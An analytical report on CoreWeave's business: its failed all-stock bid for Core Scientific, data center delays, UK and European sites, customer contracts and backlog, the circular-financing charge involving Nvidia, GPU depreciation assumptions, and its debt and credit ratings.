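Core Scientific is a Texas bitcoin miner that became one of CoreWeave's most important landlords. It left bankruptcy in January 2024 with sites that had large grid connections, which AI companies badly wanted. Intrator expected this kind of spare capacity to run out first. Core Scientific agreed to convert several of the sites for CoreWeave under 12-year contracts, which grew to cover about 590 MW.

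In June 2024, CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific for $5.75 a share in cash, but Core Scientific's board refused. On July 7, 2025, the two companies announced an all-stock deal worth about $9 billion. It would give CoreWeave about 1.3 GW of power, with the potential for another gigawatt or more.

CoreWeave claimed the purchase would eliminate more than $10 billion of future lease payments over 12 years and cut costs by $500 million a year by the end of 2027. The annual figure is the better guide to the savings, because the lease figure doesn't account for the cost of running and maintaining the buildings, which CoreWeave would take on as owner. At $500 million a year, it would take 18 years of savings to cover the $9 billion price. The deal therefore made sense mainly if the extra power and the control over construction were worth a lot.

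Shareholders objected to the price, and to how CoreWeave would pay it. For each Core Scientific share they would receive 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share, whatever CoreWeave's shares were worth when the deal closed:

value of the offer = 0.1235 × CoreWeave's share price

| CoreWeave share price | When | Value per Core Scientific share |
|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | First day of trading, March 2025 | $4.94 |
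| $165.20 | Last close before the announcement, July 2025 | $20.40 |
| $87.20 | Price Nvidia paid for new shares, January 2026 | $10.77 |

Each $10 fall in CoreWeave's share price cut the offer by about $1.24 per Core Scientific share. Core Scientific's shares had closed at $12.30 before news of the talks leaked, so the offer was worth more than that only while CoreWeave traded above about $99.60. The deal had no collar, a term that adjusts the exchange ratio if the buyer's shares move too far.

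Two Seas Capital, a large shareholder, led the opposition, arguing that the offer undervalued Core Scientific and left its shareholders exposed to a very volatile stock. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises big investors on how to vote, recommended rejecting the deal. In the deal's favor, a fixed ratio would have given shareholders the gains if CoreWeave's stock had kept rising, and Core Scientific depended heavily on CoreWeave's business whether or not they merged.

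Intrator refused to raise the offer. The shareholders voted it down on October 30, 2025, and he said CoreWeave respected their views and would continue the commercial partnership. His refusal looks reasonable given how long the savings would have taken to repay the price. The shareholders' caution also looks reasonable, because at the price Nvidia paid for CoreWeave stock three months later, they would have received about half of what CoreWeave originally offered.

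### Delays, and a new bottleneck

Senator Maria Cantwell had asked Intrator in writing after the hearing whether he expected delays to construction or other work on AI infrastructure. "No, we do not anticipate delays," he began. But he then listed things that cause delays: long waits for transformers and switchgear, tight supplies of materials, a shortage of skilled workers and overstretched local permit offices. He said CoreWeave factored all of these into its plans. The question came under a heading about tariffs, so he may have been ruling out only delays that tariffs would cause.

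Eleven days after the vote that ended its bid to buy its landlord Core Scientific, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. Intrator blamed an outside data center developer that had fallen behind schedule. He said the affected customer had agreed to a later delivery date and that the contract would keep its full value. The Wall Street Journal later reported problems at a site in Denton, Texas, that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave, where rain and wind had delayed the pouring of concrete.

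By then Intrator was describing the main limit differently. He told analysts that enough power was available for the time being and that a "powered shell", a finished building with electricity connected, was harder to find. This is consistent with what he told the Senate, which was that spare power still existed but would get scarcer. Buildings could easily be the tighter limit in 2025 and power the tighter one a few years later. But his account weakens the case that permitting held CoreWeave back, because faster federal permits wouldn't have sped up the concrete work in Denton.

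The delay also partly supports Intrator's reasons for wanting to buy Core Scientific, since an owner can put its own managers on a late project. But ownership wouldn't have prevented the delays caused by weather, and CoreWeave would have had to pay for the overruns.

CoreWeave found other capacity without the merger. Its contracted power rose from about 2.9 GW at the end of September 2025 to 3.7 GW by mid-2026. It kept leasing from several developers and had already begun investing more directly in sites such as Kenilworth, New Jersey, and Lancaster, Pennsylvania. In January 2026 Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and agreed to help it obtain land, power and buildings, with a goal of more than 5 GW by 2030. Intrator expects most of the large amount of capital this requires to come in 2027 from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to Wheatley (2026),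 in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

CoreWeave promised £1 billion of investment in Britain in May 2024, and by the end of the year it was running two data centers there with Nvidia's H200 chips. ITPro's *CoreWeave’s first two UK data centers are now operational* reports that the Crawley site, south of London, went live in October with Digital Realty as partner, and the London Docklands site followed in December with Global Switch. Both use renewable energy. Digital Realty and Global Switch are established data center landlords, so CoreWeave could skip most of the steps between a site and a running cluster. In Intrator's terms, the sites gave CoreWeave access to power but not to scale power.

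The total commitment is less clear. Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave launches first two UK data center locations* reports that CoreWeave added £750 million in October 2024. *CoreWeave Plans £1.5bn UK AI Data Center Investment* (Oladimeji, 2025) describes another £1.5 billion, announced in September 2025, as an addition to the original £1 billion. The total is £2.5 billion if the £1.5 billion includes the £750 million, and £3.25 billion if it doesn't. Either total is a promise to spend, and is a poor guide to how much computing Britain will get, or when.

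CoreWeave's newest British investment includes a deployment in Scotland with DataVita, a local company. Intrator said the investment would create one of the world's largest concentrations of "state-of-the-art, sustainable compute" and open up opportunities for growth and scientific discovery. He had told the Senate that CoreWeave looks for competitive electricity rates, but British industrial power prices are among the highest in the developed world, so cheap power can't have been the attraction. Government support and customers who want their data kept in Britain are likelier reasons.

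Britain has since expanded that support by creating AI Growth Zones, where data centers get help with planning and grid connections. DataVita's site in Lanarkshire became the center of one in January 2026. The government has also promised data centers in Scottish zones up to £24 off each megawatt-hour of electricity, which would save a site using 100 MW all year up to about £21 million. The discount is meant to encourage local use of Scottish wind power, because Scotland often has more than its lines can carry south and wind farms are then paid to switch off.

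The Scottish plan depends on a very large power supply, and there are doubts about whether it will arrive. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports a Guardian investigation's finding that a huge Scottish project, apparently the Lanarkshire zone, had misrepresented its plans to bring in as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Six weeks later, Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced financing for DataVita to expand one data center and build a second, with a £202 million guarantee from the state-owned National Wealth Fund. DataVita's managing director said that work was well advanced and "every megawatt is contracted". The financing makes the first phase much more credible, but £300 million is less than 4% of £8.2 billion, and it is still unclear where the rest of the power will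 come from. The only British sites known to be running are still the two in England.

Elsewhere in Europe, CoreWeave planned data centers in Norway, Sweden and Spain. In June 2026 CoreWeave (2026) announced that it would rent space from the Swedish company Conapto. The deal covers two Stockholm campuses that will run on renewable energy, and the first capacity was already live at one of them, according to Telecompaper's *CoreWeave expands AI cloud capacity in Sweden with Conapto deal*. As in Crawley and the Docklands, CoreWeave started quickly by moving into a data center that somebody else had built.

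## Customer contracts, debt and the charge of circular financing

CoreWeave has to buy the GPUs for its data centers, whoever owns the buildings. It expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, as Dina reports, nearly three times the revenue it expects for the year. Lenders supply much of the difference because customers have already signed contracts to rent the machines. Intrator needed the stable policy for investors that he requested from the Senate to support this borrowing.

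### From a signature to a loan

A typical deal has four steps:

1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract for a cluster.
2. A CoreWeave subsidiary borrows against the contract, with the GPUs as further collateral.
3. The subsidiary buys the GPUs and installs them.
4. The customer starts paying once the cluster works. The money covers running costs and loan payments first, and CoreWeave keeps what is left.

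Here is an example with invented numbers. The equipment costs $100 million. CoreWeave puts in $20 million and borrows $80 million at 10% interest. It repays the loan in equal yearly payments over four years. The customer pays $45 million a year for four years, and power, rent and staff cost $10 million a year.

yearly loan payment = 80 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁴) ≈ $25 million

left for CoreWeave = 45 − 10 − 25 = $10 million a year

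After four years, CoreWeave has collected $40 million on its $20 million and owns the GPUs outright.

If the site opens six months late, the customer's payments also start late, and CoreWeave owes about $4 million of interest during the delay. The company can survive that unless the delay lets the customer cancel. When an actual delay occurred in late 2025, the customer accepted a later date.

A default is much worse. If the customer stops paying after two years, CoreWeave still owes about $44 million. It then needs a new customer paying $35 million a year, or 78% of the old price, to cover its running costs and loan payments. At half the old price, it would fall almost $13 million short each year. Customers are also most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is when the GPUs would be hardest to rent out again.

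If the chips lose value early but the customer keeps paying, CoreWeave receives the same cash for four years and loses only what it hoped to earn from the old GPUs afterwards. The larger risk is that the customer can't pay, which depends heavily on who the customer is.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta

| Customer | First large contract | Later expansions | Announced maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2023, several contracts since | Not itemized publicly | None published; The Information reported plans to spend close to $10 billion by 2030 |
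| OpenAI | March 2025: up to $11.9 billion, through October 2030 | Up to $4 billion in May 2025 and $6.5 billion in September 2025 | $22.4 billion |
| Meta | September 2025: up to $14.2 billion, through December 2031 | $21 billion in April 2026 | $35.2 billion |

OpenAI also took a $350 million stake in CoreWeave as part of their first deal. Parameter reports that CoreWeave signed a sixth contract with another very large, unnamed cloud customer in the same quarter as the Meta deal.

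More customers followed in 2026. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, signed a multi-year agreement in March. In April Anthropic agreed to rent GPUs to run its Claude models, and the trading firm Jane Street committed $6 billion to CoreWeave's cloud. Jane Street separately bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

CoreWeave's backlog includes some estimates. In its results release for the third quarter of 2025, published by Business Wire, the company reported a backlog of $55.6 billion, including firm obligations and other amounts it expected to recognize as revenue. On that quarter's earnings call, CoreWeave (2025) put the firm obligations at $50 billion, so estimates made up roughly a tenth of the total. By September 2026 the backlog had more than doubled, to $132.5 billion.

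### How dependent CoreWeave still is

CoreWeave has relied on a few customers for most of its business since its AI boom began. The two largest supplied 77% of its revenue in 2024, according to its prospectus. If one of them left or used its size to demand lower prices, CoreWeave would still owe the money it borrowed to serve that customer.

Intrator answered this at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in December 2025. Lichtenberg reports that Intrator acknowledged having relied on Microsoft for 85% of revenue in the past and said no customer now made up more than 30% of the backlog. The 85% doesn't match the company's annual figures, in which Microsoft's share of revenue rose from 62% in 2024 to a peak of about 67% in 2025. The 85% was probably also a share of the backlog.

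CoreWeave's backlog became more varied in 2025, while its revenue became more dependent on Microsoft. The announced contracts support Intrator's claim about the backlog. Unless Meta and OpenAI have signed more contracts since, Meta accounts for at most 27% of the September 2026 backlog and OpenAI for at most 17%.

Microsoft contributed to this diversification. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had declined an option to buy almost $12 billion more computing from CoreWeave, and that OpenAI took the capacity instead. CoreWeave denied that any customer had canceled a contract or walked away from a commitment. Both accounts can be true, because declining an option doesn't cancel a contract. But the decision suggests that Microsoft, CoreWeave's biggest customer, wanted less additional capacity than CoreWeave was ready to sell it.

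CoreWeave's preference for large contracts gives smaller buyers lower priority. In a written answer about researchers, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Intrator explained that big, long commitments "derisk our financial operations". The preference is sensible for a company with CoreWeave's debts, because a university's one-year grant is a poor basis for a loan, even if the project is important. But it is in some tension with his argument to the same committee that more data centers serve the whole country.

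### The circular-financing charge

Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips, owns part of it and rents computing from it. Nvidia invested $100 million in 2023, and its $2 billion share purchase in January 2026 made it the second-largest shareholder, according to Capacity's *Nvidia throws CoreWeave £2bn lifeline, Huang blasts critics* (2026). In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia worth at least $6.3 billion. Longport reports that the agreement requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others.

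Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, CoreWeave spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports a sale. If the chips then sit idle, Nvidia pays to rent them. Both companies can report growth even if no outside customer wants the computing. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent telecom companies the money to buy their products, then lost much of it when those companies failed.

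Circular financing can also involve one of CoreWeave's customers. Fortune (2025) reports that investors were uneasy after Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI rents GPUs from CoreWeave, which buys them from Nvidia, so some of Nvidia's investment could return to it as revenue.

At the December 2025 conference, Intrator called circularity "the incorrect way of looking at it" and argued that companies were cooperating to relieve a shortage. In an interview with CNBC's Jim Cramer that autumn, he had said that very large technology companies were buying the infrastructure because they needed it.

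Nvidia's investments are far too small to have created most of the demand for CoreWeave's services. Its $2 billion investment would cover only about 5% of CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026. Microsoft accounted for about $3.4 billion of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and it pays mostly with money it earns from software and cloud services. Meta can pay from its advertising revenue.

But a shortage doesn't explain why Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, let alone why it promised to rent any capacity CoreWeave can't sell. If demand is as "relentless" as Intrator said at the conference, the promise should never cost Nvidia anything, and CoreWeave would hardly need it. Nvidia most likely made the promise because lenders worry about demand more than Intrator does. The promise may also let CoreWeave serve start-ups whose contracts a bank wouldn't accept as collateral. That could help start-ups,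 but it moves the risk of their failure onto Nvidia, which is also counting on them to create demand for its chips.

OpenAI is a harder case than Microsoft or Meta because its spending commitments far exceed its revenue, so it depends on continued funding from investors. Intrator said the demand came from "the most knowledgeable, most sophisticated, largest tech companies in the world". That is reassuring about Microsoft and Meta, which have large profits, but a sophisticated AI developer can still run out of money. OpenAI's contracts are worth up to $22.4 billion, about as much as CoreWeave's stock-market value in November 2026.

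In *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, written before the company's listing, Zitron (2025) called CoreWeave one of the most "rotten" companies he had come across. Since then, its revenue has grown enormously and it has not collapsed, which counts against any prediction of a quick collapse. This is weaker evidence of what will happen when the current contracts end, because until then customers owe CoreWeave the agreed price even if the market weakens.

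### How long a GPU stays useful

CoreWeave spreads the cost of its GPUs over six years in its accounts, while the rival AI cloud Nebius uses four. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that the big cloud companies were using periods similar to CoreWeave's to inflate their profits, since new chips arrive every two or three years.

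In the invented example, the $100 million of equipment brings in $35 million a year after running costs, and interest in the first year is $8 million.

profit with a six-year life = 35 − 16.7 − 8 ≈ $10 million

profit with a four-year life = 35 − 25 − 8 = $2 million

The cash is the same, but the six-year assumption makes the first year look five times as profitable. When the four-year contract ends, $33 million, a third of the purchase price, is still on the books. If nobody wants the GPUs by then, CoreWeave has to write it off.

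Intrator replies that customers do want older chips. He told CNBC in November 2025 that when a contract for a batch of Nvidia's H100 chips expired, CoreWeave rented the chips out again at 95% of the original price. On the August 2026 earnings call, he said that rental prices for older chips were back at levels last seen years ago, while those for the newest chips were "setting new highs", according to Fortune (2026).

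This is fairly strong evidence against a life of two or three years. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and a chip that keeps 95% of its rental price after its first contract isn't close to worthless. The evidence for a six-year life is weaker, because Intrator chose the examples and they come from a severe shortage, when customers will pay for old chips because they can't get new ones. Nvidia's newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so once supply catches up, an old GPU could cost more to run than it earns. Many of the contracts from the rush of 2023 should end around 2027, and the prices CoreWeave then gets for those machines will be a much better test.

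### Debt and losses

CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 recorded revenue of about $5.13 billion and a net loss of about $1.2 billion. Assets were $49.3 billion and shareholders' equity was $3.34 billion, or less than 7% of assets. A 7% fall in the value of its assets would therefore have wiped out that equity on paper, which is why the argument about how long a GPU lasts matters so much to shareholders.

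Intrator called the third quarter of 2026 a "breakout quarter". CoreWeave's operating income, its profit before interest and tax, was $207 million, and the company raised its revenue forecast for the year to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion. In the previous quarter, it had lost $49 million before interest, according to company filings cited in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

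Interest expense keeps CoreWeave from making a profit. It was 23% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the same as a year earlier, so growth has not yet reduced the burden of the company's debt relative to its revenue. Operating income was less than 6% of revenue, so CoreWeave would have to roughly quadruple its operating margin to break even at this level of interest.

Growth explains some of the gap, because CoreWeave pays for new sites before they earn anything. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39.3% in the second quarter and Google's had 35.5%, so cloud computing can be very profitable. But those are mature businesses that sell many services besides GPU rental and own far more of their infrastructure, so their margins may be well above what CoreWeave can achieve.

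CoreWeave's debt rose from about $35 billion at the end of June 2026 to $46.9 billion at the end of September. In October, the yield on one of its bonds passed 16%, and the cost of insuring its debt reached about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured amount each year. According to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), that price implies a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

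That number depends on an assumption about how much lenders would get back. With *s* for the yearly cost of insurance and *R* for the share of the debt they recover, a rough formula is:

chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5*s* ÷ (1 − *R*))

With *s* at 10%, the formula gives a 63% chance of default if lenders recover half their money and 46% if they recover a fifth. Lenders lose more in each default when they recover less, so a lower chance of default justifies the same price. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking on risk, so the true chance is probably lower than either figure. Even so, no healthy company's debt costs this much to insure.

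On October 14, the day the stock fell about 15%, Intrator wrote to his staff that there are times when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally" (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). Rising interest rates and a wider fall in AI stocks contributed to the sell-off. But a bondholder could also reasonably worry about a company that has to keep borrowing when its existing bonds yield 16%.

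The credit-rating agencies have been calmer than the market, but still cautious. In May 2025 S&P rated CoreWeave B+, well below investment grade, and expected holders of its new unsecured notes to recover only a modest amount in a default, according to *CoreWeave receives 'B+' issuer credit rating at S&P* (2025). *Fitch awards first-time 'BB-' rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included* (2025) reports that Fitch rated it one step higher, at BB-, citing the company's practice of spending only after customers had signed. This supports Intrator's claim that the borrowing follows real orders. In spring 2026 S&P kept its B+ rating but raised the outlook to positive, even though its measure of CoreWeave's debt had nearly tripled in a year to $29.9 billion, according to AllMind's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed*.

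One of CoreWeave's loans has a far better rating than the company itself. In March 2026 a subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion against contracts with Meta. Moody's rated the loan A3, which is comfortably investment grade, and Rallies' *CoreWeave Secures $8.5 B AI Infrastructure Loan, Achieves First Investment-Grade Rating* describes it as the first GPU-backed loan to be rated investment grade. The rating depends heavily on Meta's ability to pay, because Meta's payments go to these lenders before they reach the parent company.

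That protection comes at the expense of everyone else with a claim on CoreWeave. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investment newsletter, overstates the problem when it argues that the contract leaves nothing for shareholders, since the parent can still receive what remains after the loan payments. But each time CoreWeave pledges one of its best contracts to a separate group of lenders, its ordinary bondholders and shareholders have to rely more on the weaker contracts. So a good rating on a secured loan and a 16% yield on an unsecured bond can both be reasonable.

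CoreWeave is now relying more on loans tied to customer contracts, which are cheaper than its junk bonds. On November 10, 2026, its finance chief said it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It planned another contract-linked loan, and early talks suggested a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds paid. Intrator has been selling some of his CoreWeave shares since post-listing restrictions ended in August 2025, under what his SEC filings describe as a prearranged trading plan.

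Intrator also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) notes that this money doesn't count as debt. The prepayments are encouraging because they suggest that customers expect CoreWeave to survive. But CoreWeave owes them computing in return, which it can't deliver until the GPUs are running in a finished building.
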